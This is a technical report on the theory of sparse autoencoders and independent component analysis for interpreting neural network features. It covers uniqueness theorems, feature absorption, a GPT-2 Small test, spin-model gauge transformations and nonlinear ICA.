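If the latents are independent and each has a Laplace distribution, the prior is a product of one factor per latent, p(z) ∝ Π exp(−α|zⱼ|), and its negative logarithm is α Σ|zⱼ| plus a constant. Multiplying the whole expression by 2σ² gives the SAE objective with λ = ασ². *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* (2016) derives the penalty this way, assuming independence from the outset. An SAE's activities can't be negative, so the exponential distribution, the positive half of the Laplace, fits them better.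 *Non-negative sparse coding* interprets a closely related objective as ICA with noise and exponentially distributed components.

A product prior has zero total correlation, so on this interpretation an SAE fits independent causes that are usually near zero. When there are only as many directions as dimensions, minimizing the L1 penalty can recover the same axes as ICA. For the two Laplace sources in the previous section, the average sum of absolute values is 1.41 on the sources' own axes and 1.50 after a 45-degree rotation.

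Interpreting the L1 penalty as a Laplace prior explains the penalty's form better than it explains why the method works. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) points out that a Laplace variable is almost never exactly zero, so the prior does not describe features that are usually absent. The paper adds that even when coefficients do follow a Laplace distribution, minimizing an L1 penalty is not a good way to estimate them.

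### Where sparsity and independence part

Assuming independence in a prior does not make the fitted latents independent. The average penalty is the sum of the latents' separate average activities, so it contains no information about which latents are active together. Suppose that two latents are each on, with an activity of 1, for 10% of tokens (the words and word pieces that a language model reads):

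| How the two latents fire | Average summed activity | Total correlation in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.20 | 0 |
| Never together | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| Always together | 0.20 | 0.47 |

Dependence between latents affects the objective only when the same activations can be written with less total activity. If the two latents always fire together and their directions are perpendicular, one latent pointing midway between them can replace both. Its activity would be √2 (about 1.41) instead of a total of 2, so the average would fall from 0.20 to 0.14.

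But if the dictionary has a spare latent, a similar replacement also lowers the L1 penalty when the two latents are independent. They coincide on 1% of tokens, and a third latent could take over those tokens with an activity of 1.41. Each original latent would be on for the remaining 9%, so the average summed activity would fall from 0.200 to 0.194. The three latents would be dependent, with the total correlation rising from zero to 0.016 bits, because no two of them would ever fire on the same token.

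TopK has no L1 penalty, but its latents can't be independent either if exactly k of them fire on every token. Once we know which k are on, we know all the others are off.

Liu and Han compared the ICA components of language models with the directions of publicly available SAEs. They found that many components had a recognizably similar SAE direction, but the match was only partial.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

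Minimizing the penalty does not guarantee independence, so the uniqueness theorem for ICA does not apply to SAEs. Sparse dictionaries have their own uniqueness theorems, which assume that each activation uses few directions.

Even if we know the dictionary, an activation may have more than one sparse code. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard rule that if the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different codes with at most m active latents each. Subtracting one such code from the other would give a combination of at most 2m directions, with coefficients that are not all zero, that adds up to zero. This is impossible when the spark is greater than 2m.

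The previous section's three directions in a plane have a spark of 3. If only one source is active at a time, every activation lies along one of the three directions and its code is unique. If two can be active at once, we can write almost any point in the plane using any of the three pairs, so the code is ambiguous. We can therefore use sparsity to identify sources that no linear basis could separate, but only if the sources are sparse enough.

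In interpretability, the dictionary is unknown too. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the same spark condition can be enough to identify it. Suppose the true dictionary meets this condition and has m directions, every activation uses at most k of them, and the data include enough varied examples of every combination of k directions. Then any dictionary of m directions that reproduces the data exactly, with at most k active at a time, matches the true one up to order, sign and scale.

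The reason is easiest to see for k = 2. Activations that use directions 1 and 2 lie in one plane, those that use 1 and 3 lie in another, and the two planes meet along direction 1. If each plane contains enough examples, some pair of the rival dictionary's directions must account for several of them and so span that plane. The rival dictionary's planes therefore meet along the same lines as the original planes, and its directions lie along those lines.

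The theorem does not require the features to be independent, which is an advantage over ICA. But it does require every combination of k features to occur, which takes a very large number of examples. With random activities, k + 1 examples of each combination are enough. That means 646,800 examples for 100 features used three at a time, and more than 10³⁸ for 24,576 features used ten at a time. Hillar and Sommer note that much less data seems to be enough in computer experiments. They leave open what happens with noise and whether a training algorithm will find the dictionary.

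Training can fail even on simple data. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 activations, each combining five of 100 random directions in 80 dimensions. The spark condition almost certainly holds for this data, but the directions learned by a standard SAE had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 to their matched true directions. An SAE trained to put its latents in order reached 0.81 on the same data, so a shortage of examples can't fully explain the standard SAE's poor result. Klindt and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the one-step encoder, which is too simple to find the best sparse code, and suggest that this may also be why separate training runs can return different latents.

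### A recovery theorem for SAEs, and its limit on co-occurrence

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved what they believe to be the first guarantee that an SAE training algorithm recovers the true features. They also dropped the requirement that the analyst know the number of features. Under their definition, a set of features is identifiable if every other admissible description of the data either contains nearly the same directions or splits some of them into pieces that can be combined to give the originals.

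They prove identifiability under several conditions. Each activation must contain at most a fixed number of features, each feature must be reasonably strong when present, and the features' directions must be nearly perpendicular. Also, among the tokens that contain one feature, the share that contain any other given feature must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features (far below 1% for 10,000 features).

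The limit also seems to matter in practice. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, the share of features recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

The guarantee applies to a simplified version of an algorithm that adjusts each latent's bias until the latent fires at a chosen frequency. The proof assumes random Gaussian directions and latents that train without influencing one another, so it requires a very large SAE. If each latent fires on 1% of tokens and each activation contains three equally strong features, the proof requires roughly a million latents per feature, while Chen and colleagues used three or fewer per feature in their simulations. That gap looks like a weakness of the proof technique and is little evidence against the method.

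The limit on co-occurrence is harder to dismiss, because a feature that appears only when another is present has a co-occurrence of 100%, however many features there are. For example, "short" appears only among words that begin with "s", and text about geometry appears only within mathematical text. The recovery theorem does not cover such pairs, and they also violate Hillar and Sommer's requirement that every combination occur.

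### What an optimal dictionary must look like

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) asks what must be true of any dictionary that minimizes the L1 objective when every activation has its best possible z. He makes no assumption about how the data arose.

To illustrate the argument, suppose we tilt the direction of one latent, j, slightly towards that of another, d, by an amount ε, and reduce d's activity on each token by ε times j's activity. The reconstruction stays the same, because j now supplies what d lost. The average activity of d falls by ε times the average activity of j. But the tilt also lengthens j's direction by about ε cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions, so j's activity must rise in proportion when we scale the direction back to length 1. The total average activity of the two latents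 therefore falls by ε(1 − cos θ) times j's average activity.

The change has another cost if j is ever active while d is off, because d's activity would then become negative. To prevent that, we have to raise d's activity on every token by ε times the highest activity that j reaches while d is off, and let b cancel the shift. The two latents can therefore withstand this change only if

(highest zⱼ while d is off) ≥ (1 − cos θ) × (average zⱼ)

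Dorrell's full condition covers all the latents at once. Each token on which d is off gives a point with one coordinate per latent, equal to the latent's activity divided by its average, minus 1. The negated cosines between d's direction and every latent's direction must form a point inside the convex hull of these points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For a pair of latents, this gives the inequality above and a second limit, which prevents latents that are never off together from pointing in very similar directions.

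The inequality depends on the range of one latent's activity while another is off, and hardly at all on how often the two fire together. For example, if j fires at strength 1 on 1% of tokens and is perpendicular to d, a single token on which j reaches 0.01 while d is off is enough to satisfy it. Dorrell calls features range-independent if turning one off leaves the range of the others unchanged. Independent features that are sometimes off usually have this property, but so do many strongly correlated features. Mutually exclusive categories can also be stable, even though they are statistically dependent. The L1 objective therefore allows a good deal of dependence that ICA is designed to remove.

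### Splitting, absorption and growing width

Hierarchical features fail the condition. For example, if latent d represents words that begin with "s" and latent j represents "short", j is never active while d is off. The left side is then zero, so the inequality can hold only if cos θ = 1, which would make the two directions identical.

Trained SAEs have shown both feature absorption and feature splitting. In one example of absorption, the latent for words that begin with "s" stops firing on "short", and the latent for "short" makes its contribution instead. In splitting, a broad latent in a small SAE is replaced by several narrow ones in a larger SAE. For example, a latent for text in base64, a way of writing data as characters, split into latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII text. Both outcomes turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. Dorrell describes absorption as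 a kind of splitting in which one category is "none of the others".

Absorption may reduce summed activity only slightly. Suppose the broad feature is on for 10% of tokens and the narrow one for 1%, both with strength 1 and with perpendicular directions. The average summed activity is 0.110 with separate latents and 0.104 with absorption. Absorption also lowers the total correlation, from 0.034 bits to 0.001. Someone choosing between these two descriptions by total correlation would therefore also pick the absorbed one, so absorption is not specific to the L1 penalty.

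So a missing broad latent is poor evidence that the network lacks the broad feature. The network might well represent "begins with s" on every word that does, and the optimal dictionary's latent for it would still not fire on "short".

Features keep splitting as the SAE grows, rather than settling into some natural set. Dorrell shows that a new latent can lower the loss if the reconstruction error on any activation is longer than λ. At the optimum, the penalty leaves an error of λ along the direction of every active latent. If two perpendicular latents are active together, the error is therefore at least √2 λ, which is long enough for a new latent to lower the loss. With unlimited width, the best solution has at most one active latent per activation. Each latent represents a ray from b and is shared by all activations on that ray. Activations within λ of b need no latent.

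Such a dictionary is extremely sparse, but when an activation combines a topic, a language and a tone, the dictionary doesn't separate them. Chen and colleagues exclude it by requiring the dictionary's directions to be nearly perpendicular, since activations that share a feature tend to point in similar directions. The L1 objective doesn't require this.

At realistic widths, an SAE has to divide its latents among the features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models training as choosing how many latents nᵢ to allocate to each feature i to minimize Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), where pᵢ is the feature's frequency and Lᵢ is the loss on it. If the loss on a common feature keeps falling as it receives more latents, which can happen when the feature is curved, a wider SAE may use its extra latents to refine that feature before it finds rarer ones. The number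 of latents is then a poor estimate of the number of features.

### A test on GPT-2 Small

Dorrell checked the convex-hull condition on existing SAEs for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. The main SAE has 24,576 latents and reads the residual stream at layer 8. About 3,700 of its latents fired on more than 0.5% of tokens in OpenWebText, the web text it was trained on. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition, and none of the larger sets he tried did either. Those sets had up to 100 latents each and centred on the 25 latents closest to violating it.

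Passing is weak evidence for the theory, because a single token can satisfy the inequality for a pair. The failures on other data are more informative. Dorrell found no violating pairs on English Wikipedia, but found some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia it fires so widely that a latent for words like "as" and "like" is active only when the foreign-word latent is also active. On the training data, latents for such words almost always fire without the foreign-word latent.

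He also applied the layer-8 SAE to other layers, using the same text. The number of violating pairs was 146 at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, zero at layers 7 and 9, and 3 at layer 10. Violations become more common further from the training layer, but not symmetrically, since layer 6 has more than layer 10 and both are two layers away.

The hierarchies in French text and code appeared because the dictionary no longer suited its input; the same latents did not form them in the training data. An analyst who studied the SAE only on French text could easily mistake such a hierarchy for structure in the network. The clean result on OpenWebText shows that the latents are consistent with the objective, but this could be true whether or not the network uses them.

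### Can analysts correct for the distortions?

Defenders of SAEs can reply that analysts can correct for a known distortion. If theory predicts that a broad latent will have gaps where narrower ones fire, an analyst can look for those gaps and fill them in. Analysts can also treat some pairs of dense latents as one variable. In SAEs for the language model Gemma 2, Sun and colleagues found latents that fire on 10 to 50% of inputs and come in pairs with opposite directions. Dorrell proves that a single quantity that is active more than half the time should produce such a pair, because activities can't be negative. When Sun and colleagues used an SAE that allows negative activities, the pairs disappeared.

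Researchers can also change the objective. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that the sparsity penalty's prior treats successive tokens as independent, because the penalty is a sum over tokens as well as latents. But language model activations are far from independent over time, since the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. Lubana and colleagues therefore split each activation into a part predictable from the context and a new part, and assume independence over time only for the new part.

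Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, make a similar correction for image models. A standard SAE's objective has the same value if we shuffle the patches of an image, so it doesn't encourage the SAE to describe neighbouring patches with the same latents. They added a term that does, along with a separate component for edges and small objects. The new method recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. The synthetic images had the kind of spatial structure that the new term assumes, which favours the method, but its latents also matched concepts better on activations from DINOv2, a real vision model. Its reconstructions were less accurate, mostly in fine detail.

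These results support the claim that researchers can correct the distortions, at least when they know what kind of dependence to expect. Neighbouring patches and successive tokens are easy cases because their order is given, but researchers usually don't know which features contain which others. Matryoshka SAEs help preserve broad latents without anyone specifying this hierarchy. They train nested dictionaries and require the smaller ones to reconstruct the input by themselves. But the analyst still chooses the sizes of the dictionaries and how much weight each one gets, and those choices affect which latents the SAE learns.

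## The case that low order belongs to the description

Recoding the three coins changed their interaction order without changing the data. Beretta and colleagues make a similar but more general argument that a model is not simple just because its interactions involve only pairs of variables. Their paper is about statistical models of binary data and does not discuss artificial networks, but the argument applies to any search for features that relies on interaction order.

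### Spin models and product operators

Physicists call a variable that is always +1 or −1 a spin. A product operator is the product of the spins in some group, such as s₁, s₁s₃ or s₁s₂s₄. With n spins there are 2ⁿ − 1 product operators, so four spins have 15: four single spins, six pairs, four triples and the product of all four.

A spin model is a selection of these operators, with one adjustable coefficient g for each. It gives the configuration s the probability

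p(s) = (1/Z) exp( Σ g_μ φ_μ(s) )

where φ_μ is the operator for group μ and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Selecting all the single spins and pairs gives the pairwise model, but any other selection is equally legitimate, and four spins allow 2¹⁵ = 32,768 of them. Each spin model is also the maximum-entropy distribution that matches the data's averages of the selected operators. Selecting operators therefore means deciding in advance which averages matter, and Beretta and colleagues warn that an analyst who selects only pairs may overlook patterns that come from larger groups.

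### The same model in different variables

A gauge transformation replaces the n spins with n product operators, none of which is a product of the others. Because the change is reversible, every product of old spins corresponds to exactly one product of new ones. A model with seven operators therefore still has seven after the transformation, with the same coefficients, and it assigns every observation the same probability as before.

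Beretta and colleagues illustrate this with four spins. Their starting model contains all seven products of s₁, s₂ and s₃ and leaves s₄ out, so s₄ is a fair coin that has nothing to do with the others. One suitable transformation introduces new spins σ₁ to σ₄ with s₁ = σ₁σ₂, s₂ = σ₂σ₃, s₃ = σ₃σ₄ and s₄ = σ₄. Since the square of any spin is 1, the seven operators become:

| Old variables | New variables |
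|---|---|
| s₁ | σ₁σ₂ |
| s₂ | σ₂σ₃ |
| s₃ | σ₃σ₄ |
| s₁s₂ | σ₁σ₃ |
| s₂s₃ | σ₂σ₄ |
| s₁s₃ | σ₁σ₂σ₃σ₄ |
| s₁s₂s₃ | σ₁σ₄ |

The triple has become a pair, and one of the pairs has become an interaction among all four spins. In the old variables the fourth spin was irrelevant, while in the new ones it interacts with each of the other three. Gauge transformations connect 15 models in this way. If we ignore how the spins are numbered, there are four types:

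| Models of this type | Single spins | Pairs | Triples | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

To count the transformations of four spins, we choose the new variables one at a time. The first can be any of the 15 operators and the second any of the remaining 14. The third cannot be either of those or their product, which leaves 12, and by the same reasoning the fourth has 8 options. That makes 15 × 14 × 12 × 8 = 20,160 transformations, or 840 sets of variables if their order doesn't matter. Three spins have 168 transformations, and ten have about 4 × 10²⁹.

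### Equal fit and equal complexity

A defender of pairwise models might reply that they are simpler even when another model fits equally well. Beretta and colleagues test this with a measure from the theory of description length. Stating the best coefficients of a model with k operators, fitted to N observations, takes about

(k/2) log₂(N/2π) + c bits.

The first term depends only on the number of coefficients and the amount of data. The second term, the stochastic complexity c, is the logarithm of ∫ √det J(g) dg. Here J is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the distribution changes as the coefficients change. Roughly, c measures how many distinguishable distributions the model can produce.

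The argument that gauge transformations leave c unchanged uses two hypothetical analysts. Alice wants to know which model best describes her data, and Bob has the same data after a gauge transformation. Every model that Alice considers has a counterpart in Bob's variables that gives the same observations the same probabilities. Alice's comparison of any two models must therefore agree with Bob's comparison of their counterparts, so a model and its counterpart must be equally complex. This means a pairwise model is no simpler than its higher-order counterparts.

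The calculation behind this uses loops. A loop is a set of operators whose product is always 1, such as s₁, s₂ and s₁s₂. The normalizing constant is

Z = 2ⁿ Π cosh(g_μ) × Σ Π tanh(g_μ)

where the first product runs over all the model's operators, and the sum has one term for each loop, including an empty one. Gauge transformations preserve products, so they turn loops into loops of the same length. Z is therefore the same function of the coefficients before and after, and since J consists of second derivatives of log Z, c is the same as well. Beretta and colleagues put models that gauge transformations can turn into one another in the same complexity class. The 32,768 models of four spins fall into only 46 classes.

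### Why fully connected pairwise models are complex

Loops also explain why some models are simpler than others with the same number of coefficients. If s₁ and s₂ both average 0.9, the average of s₁s₂ must lie between 0.8 and 1. The three averages constrain one another, so the model can produce fewer distinguishable distributions than three unrelated operators could. Adding s₁s₂ to a model with only s₁ and s₂ doesn't increase c. Longer loops impose weaker constraints. An operator that belongs to no loop adds log₂ π, or about 1.65 bits, to c.

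The simplest models therefore concentrate their interactions on a few variables. The starting model in the four-spin example has a stochastic complexity of 4.02 bits. Replacing its one triple, s₁s₂s₃, with the single spin s₄ gives a pairwise model that still has seven coefficients but has a complexity of 7.17 bits.

From cases like this, Beretta and colleagues conjecture that a model's complexity depends on how much its loops overlap. A fully connected pairwise model spreads its interactions evenly over all the variables and has many loops with no operator in common, so its coefficients constrain one another weakly and it can fit almost any sample reasonably well. They suggest that this flexibility explains why pairwise models have described data from neurons to voting so well. The conjecture is consistent with Merchan and Nemenman's finding that pairwise models can approximate systems with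 no pairwise interactions. However, Beretta and colleagues enumerated all the models only for up to four spins.

For network activations, the difference in complexity is less important than the gauge argument. The 3.15-bit difference between the two seven-coefficient models counts only once for the whole dataset, so with 10,000 observations, fitting better by 0.001 bits per observation would outweigh it. Beretta and colleagues estimate that c becomes negligible once the observations greatly outnumber the coefficients. A pairwise model of 768 binary variables has 295,296 coefficients, and researchers can easily record many more observations than that. For the 24,576 latents of the GPT-2 sparse autoencoder in the previous section, a pairwise model would have about 302 million coefficients, so its complexity could still matter.

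### When Alice and Bob both insist on pairs

Alice and Bob will agree as long as each considers every model. Suppose each considers only pairwise models, a restriction that Beretta and colleagues do not examine in their thought experiment. With three spins, a pairwise model uses six of the seven operators and omits the product of all three. If Bob's variables are σ₁ = s₂, σ₂ = s₃ and σ₃ = s₁s₂s₃, then his triple product σ₁σ₂σ₃ is Alice's s₁. Alice therefore assumes that the coefficient of s₁s₂s₃ is zero, while Bob assumes that the coefficient of s₁ is zero. Both would describe their assumptions as "no interactions beyond pairs", but they can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. If s₁ is +1 nine times in ten and the other two spins are independent fair coins, Alice finds no interactions, whereas Bob finds 0.53 bits of third-order dependence.

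This objection is serious for measuring interaction order in whatever variables happen to be available, but much less damaging to a search for the best variables. Applying two gauge transformations in sequence gives another gauge transformation, and each can be undone, so Alice and Bob can reach exactly the same descriptions. If both search all 168 transformations, they will find the same minimum, whether they minimize order, information beyond pairs, or total correlation. The lowest order within a fixed set of transformations is therefore a property of the data and doesn't depend on which of these descriptions the search starts from.

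The minimum order can also be informative. None of the 15 models in the four-spin example is pairwise, so if all seven coefficients are nonzero, no gauge transformation can reduce the order below three.

Beretta and colleagues propose a test of this kind for whether data are genuinely pairwise: compare a pairwise model with its gauge-transformed versions. These all have the same number of coefficients and the same complexity, so only fit can distinguish them. For the full pairwise model, choosing the version that fits best is equivalent to choosing the variables with the least information beyond pairs. The best achievable fit, measured as log probability per observation, is minus the entropy of the fitted model, and information beyond pairs is that entropy minus the entropy of the data. Gauge transformations don't change the entropy of the data, so the version with the best fit also has the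 least information beyond pairs. Supporters of the criterion can therefore accept this test, even though it comes from an argument against giving low order a special status, provided there is a reason to search gauge transformations in particular.

### A unique answer within a fixed set

The search can even have a unique answer within this set of transformations. If we write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, multiplying two spins becomes the XOR operation, which gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. A gauge transformation is then an invertible matrix of zeros and ones, and finding the one with the lowest total correlation is a binary version of ICA. Painsky, Rosset and Feder (2018) report in *Linear Independent Component Analysis over Finite Fields* that Yeredor proved that if independent binary sources are mixed by an invertible XOR transformation, only one matrix recovers them, apart from their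 order.

The proof can be short if no source is constant or a fair coin. The average of a product of independent spins is the product of their averages, so two spins that average 0.8 and 0.6 have a product that averages 0.48. The product is closer to a fair coin than either spin, so it has more entropy. In any invertible mixture, we can pair each new variable with a different source it contains. Each new variable then has at least as much entropy as its source, and strictly more if it mixes in another. The joint entropy is still the sum of the sources' entropies, so any set of variables that mixes sources has a positive total correlation.

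Fair coins cause the same problem here that Gaussian variables cause in Comon's theorem, because multiplying a fair coin by any independent spin gives another fair coin. In the noisy coins example at the start of this report, two of the underlying variables are fair, and 12 of the 28 sets of three variables that gauge transformations can reach have a total correlation of zero.

Finding the sources is also difficult with many variables. The greedy algorithm that Painsky and colleagues propose calculates the entropy of every possible product, sorts the results and takes the lowest ones that are not products of those already chosen. With 10,000 samples, it recovered up to 12 randomly mixed sources, but did not recover them perfectly when there were more. The number of products doubles with each added variable, so calculating the entropy of every product is infeasible for 768 variables. They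 also propose a faster but somewhat less accurate version that works on small blocks of variables.

The larger difficulty is justifying a search over gauge transformations at all. An analyst could apply them to the latents of a sparse autoencoder by recording each latent only as on (+1) or off (−1). But a product of many such variables depends on whether an even or odd number of them are off, and nothing about a network's architecture makes this especially natural for the network to use. The earlier argument for linear coordinates, that the next layer can read them directly, does not apply to these products.

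### Relabelling the states

Four binary variables have about 21 trillion transformations if we allow every reversible recoding, instead of 20,160. Such a recoding can assign the 16 states to the 16 patterns of four new variables in any way. *Generalized Independent Component Analysis Over Finite Alphabets* (Painsky, Rosset and Feder, 2015) searches these relabellings for one that makes the bits as independent as possible. One example uses the ASCII code, which represents each character with eight bits, and character frequencies from about 183 million words of the New York Times. The entropies of the standard bits summed to 5.53 bits, while their joint entropy was 4.83, so the total correlation, which is the difference, was 0.70 bits. Relabelling reduced the sum to 4.85 and the total correlation to 0.02.

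The new bits are almost independent, but there is no reason to think they represent anything about the characters. The standard code has a bit that distinguishes capital letters from small ones, but nothing in a search for independence favors keeping it. The search uses only the probabilities of the characters, so it would return the same set of codes if equally common characters swapped meanings.

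*Large Alphabet Source Coding using Independent Component Analysis* (Painsky, Rosset and Feder, 2016) shows that a simple relabelling can make the bits nearly independent. The relabelling sorts the states from least to most probable and numbers them in that order in binary. With ten or more bits, the total correlation after sorting, averaged over all possible distributions with equal weight, is below about 0.016 bits, apart from a term that vanishes as the number of states grows.

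This result is weaker than it sounds, because a distribution drawn in this way has little dependence to begin with. Its average total correlation before sorting is below 0.61 bits. Relabelling is also limited because it can only rearrange the probabilities of the states. Painsky and colleagues give the example of one state with a probability of two thirds and many others that share the rest equally. With ten bits, even the best relabelling leaves a total correlation of about 2.25 bits, and the amount grows in proportion to the number of bits. So for discrete data, when every recoding is allowed, the criterion still measures a property of the list of probabilities, but that property does not depend on what the states are.

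### Independence for any continuous data

Continuous data have no such limit. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a construction, published by Darmois in 1952 and generalized by Hyvärinen and Pajunen in 1999, that turns any two continuous variables into independent ones. We keep x₁ and replace x₂ with

z = P(x₂ < observed value | x₁)

which is the percentile of x₂ among cases with the same x₁. If x₁ is a person's height and x₂ is their weight, z is the person's weight percentile among people of that height. At every height, percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so knowing someone's height tells us nothing about z. The recoding is also reversible, because height and percentile together determine weight. With more variables, we can continue in the same way and take the percentile of each variable given all the earlier ones.

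The construction also works in the other direction, with weight and the percentile of height among people of that weight, or starting from a combination of the two, such as their ratio. Every starting variable leads to an independent pair, so there are infinitely many solutions. We can also get another independent pair by taking one solution, stretching each variable until it is Gaussian and rotating the pair by any angle.

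Non-Gaussianity therefore cannot make the solution unique when all smooth, reversible changes of coordinates are allowed, although it does in linear ICA. The amount of dependence left cannot identify the right solution either, because it is zero for every solution and every dataset, whether or not the data came from independent sources.

### What a threshold does to interaction order

Even a simple change to each variable separately can alter the interaction order if it discards information. Macke, Opper and Bethge (2010), in *An analytically tractable model of neural population activity*, studied model neurons that fire when their input is above a threshold. The inputs are jointly Gaussian, so they have only pairwise interactions, but the on-or-off outputs also have higher-order ones.

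The size of the effect depends heavily on the number of neurons. When each neuron fires 10% of the time and each pair has a correlation of 0.1, the pairwise model captures 98.7% of the total correlation among five neurons. In a very large population with the same firing rate and correlation, it captures only 57%.

The difference arises because the neurons share part of their input, and the fraction that fires rises smoothly with that shared input. The pairwise model is the maximum-entropy distribution that matches the firing rate and the correlations between pairs. In the limit of a large population, it allows only two values for this fraction. With the numbers above, Macke and colleagues' formula gives 9% and 91%, so the model would have nearly the whole population firing at once in about 1.4% of cases. Ruling out such bursts requires interactions of every order, even though a single shared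 quantity causes all the dependence.

The measured order also depends partly on the threshold between "on" and "off", whether that threshold is the analyst's choice or a property of the neuron. If the threshold makes the neurons fire about half the time, the pairwise model remains a close approximation even for large populations.

*A simple mechanism for higher-order correlations in integrate-and-fire neurons* (2013) reports that more realistic simulated neurons with shared input also develop strong higher-order correlations. How much this matters for real recordings is less clear. According to the review *Modeling the correlated activity of neural populations* (2018), the importance of the difference between thresholded Gaussian and pairwise models is still debated.

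Thresholding differs from the earlier examples because it cannot be undone. The Gaussian inputs and the binary outputs are not two descriptions of the same information, so the results do not show that both orders are equally valid. They do show a practical risk in recording sparse autoencoder latents only as on or off, since large higher-order interactions among the latents could come from one shared influence that would be easy to describe in the original activations. But if the network itself applies a threshold, as a ReLU does, the resulting interactions are present in the next layer's inputs.

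### Restoring uniqueness

The constructions of Darmois and of Painsky and colleagues show that the criterion needs a restriction on the permitted transformations, but not that every restriction is arbitrary. Linearity is one candidate, and researchers in nonlinear ICA have found several others that restore uniqueness without requiring linear mixing. The standard versions assume that there are as many sources as dimensions and that a reversible function turns the sources into the observations, so they don't apply without modification to a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions.

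One repair uses an auxiliary variable, something observed alongside the data that changes how the sources are distributed. It might be the time segment of a recording or the country in an international study. The sources must be independent of one another within each segment, and their distributions must differ enough between segments. Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof for the case in which source i has the log density

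bᵢ(sᵢ) + λᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ)

in each segment, where only the number λᵢ changes from one segment to another. The log density of an observation also includes a term for how the unknown mixing function stretches space, but this term is the same in every segment. Subtracting the log density in one segment from that in another therefore removes both the stretching term and bᵢ, and leaves a weighted sum of the functions qᵢ(sᵢ). Any rival solution has to give the same sums. If there are more segments than sources and the weights vary enough, the rival's functions must be a linear mixture of the true ones, which linear ICA can then separate. The result is unique up to order and a separate transformation of each source, though this can lose information. In the simplest models, only the squares of the sources are recoverable.

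For a language model, the auxiliary variable could be the document or website that a text comes from. A layer with 768 dimensions would need at least 769 sufficiently different segments, which a large text collection can easily supply, and the frequencies of topics and languages clearly differ between websites. The assumption of independence within each segment is much harder to justify. The word "short" begins with "s" on every website, so a feature for the word and a feature for its first letter are not independent within any of them. Analysts can check the assumption indirectly, because if it holds for two auxiliary variables, such as website and date, both should lead to the same sources.

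A uniqueness theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the answer. In *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Jiang (2026) derives how much data the auxiliary-variable method needs. The required number of samples is proportional to the dimension and to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, and it falls as the auxiliary variable becomes more informative. Simulations confirmed the predictions about dimension and informativeness, but not the prediction that error falls in proportion to n^(−0.5), where n is the number of samples. Jiang presents a run with a larger model as progress, but the exponent in that run was −0.0014, so additional data made practically no difference.

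A second repair uses the order of the observations. If each source depends on its own past but is independent of the other sources at every time lag, a correct solution must satisfy many more conditions than Darmois's construction does. Hyvärinen and colleagues report proofs that the solution is then unique, provided the dependence over time is sufficiently strong and non-Gaussian. Lubana and colleagues found that language model activations do depend strongly on earlier tokens. But features of text also predict other features later on. For example, a question mark makes an answer more likely, and an opening bracket makes a closing one more likely. Attention, which moves information between tokens in a transformer, can create such links directly.

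Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, instead use two different views of the same sources, such as recordings from two instruments. They train a classifier to distinguish matched pairs of observations from mismatched ones, which it can do only by using what the two views share. They prove that this recovers the sources if noise affects each source separately and the views are different enough. To apply the theorem to two language models that read the same text, we would have to assume that both models represent the same sources and differ only by separate noise on each source. Whether different networks share features in this sense is part of what researchers hope to discover.

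The remaining repairs restrict the mixing function. A strict restriction can rule out nonlinearity altogether. For example, Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that a smooth function that preserves all lengths and angles locally must be a rotation or reflection plus a shift. Other researchers they cite obtained uniqueness with weaker restrictions, such as assuming that the function is piecewise linear. This assumption is somewhat plausible for networks with ReLUs, which compute piecewise linear functions of their inputs. But it applies to the function from the unknown sources to the activations, and we can infer little about that function from a network's architecture until we know what the sources are.

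Structural sparsity, another restriction of this type, requires each source to influence only a few of the observed variables. A sparse autoencoder instead requires only a few latents to be active at a time. A feature could be rare and still change every neuron in a layer whenever it appears. Structural sparsity might be reasonable in a layer where many features line up with individual neurons, but in superposition each feature may be spread over many neurons. In a residual stream, rotating the axes can turn a source that influences three coordinates into one that influences all of them. The assumption therefore needs a basis that is already at least partly privileged, and it is hardest to defend in the residual stream, where analysts most need help choosing a basis.

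## Choosing the basis by description length instead of order

Alice and Bob could reach opposite conclusions because each considered only pairwise models, and a gauge transformation can turn a pairwise model into one with larger interactions. A third approach still searches for the best basis but ignores interaction order. It scores each candidate by the number of bits needed to state the model and then the data, and it searches a family of models that has the same members in every gauge. *Statistical Inference of Minimally Complex Models* (de Mulatier, Mazza and Marsili, 2021) gives the fullest version for binary data.

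### Models made of independent blocks

A minimally complex model sorts variables into blocks. It allows every interaction, of any order, within a block and none between blocks. The variables can be the original ones or any product operators that could replace them. For example, one model puts s₁ and s₂ in a block and s₃ by itself, while another puts s₁s₂ and s₂s₃ in a block and s₃ by itself.

We can also define a block without choosing variables, as a set of operators that contains the product of any two of its members. If r of them generate the rest by multiplication, the block has 2ʳ − 1 operators. The model in the previous section with all seven products of s₁, s₂ and s₃ is a single block with r = 3. Gauge transformations preserve products, so they turn a block into a block of the same size. A minimally complex model therefore stays minimally complex, whereas a pairwise model may not stay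 pairwise.

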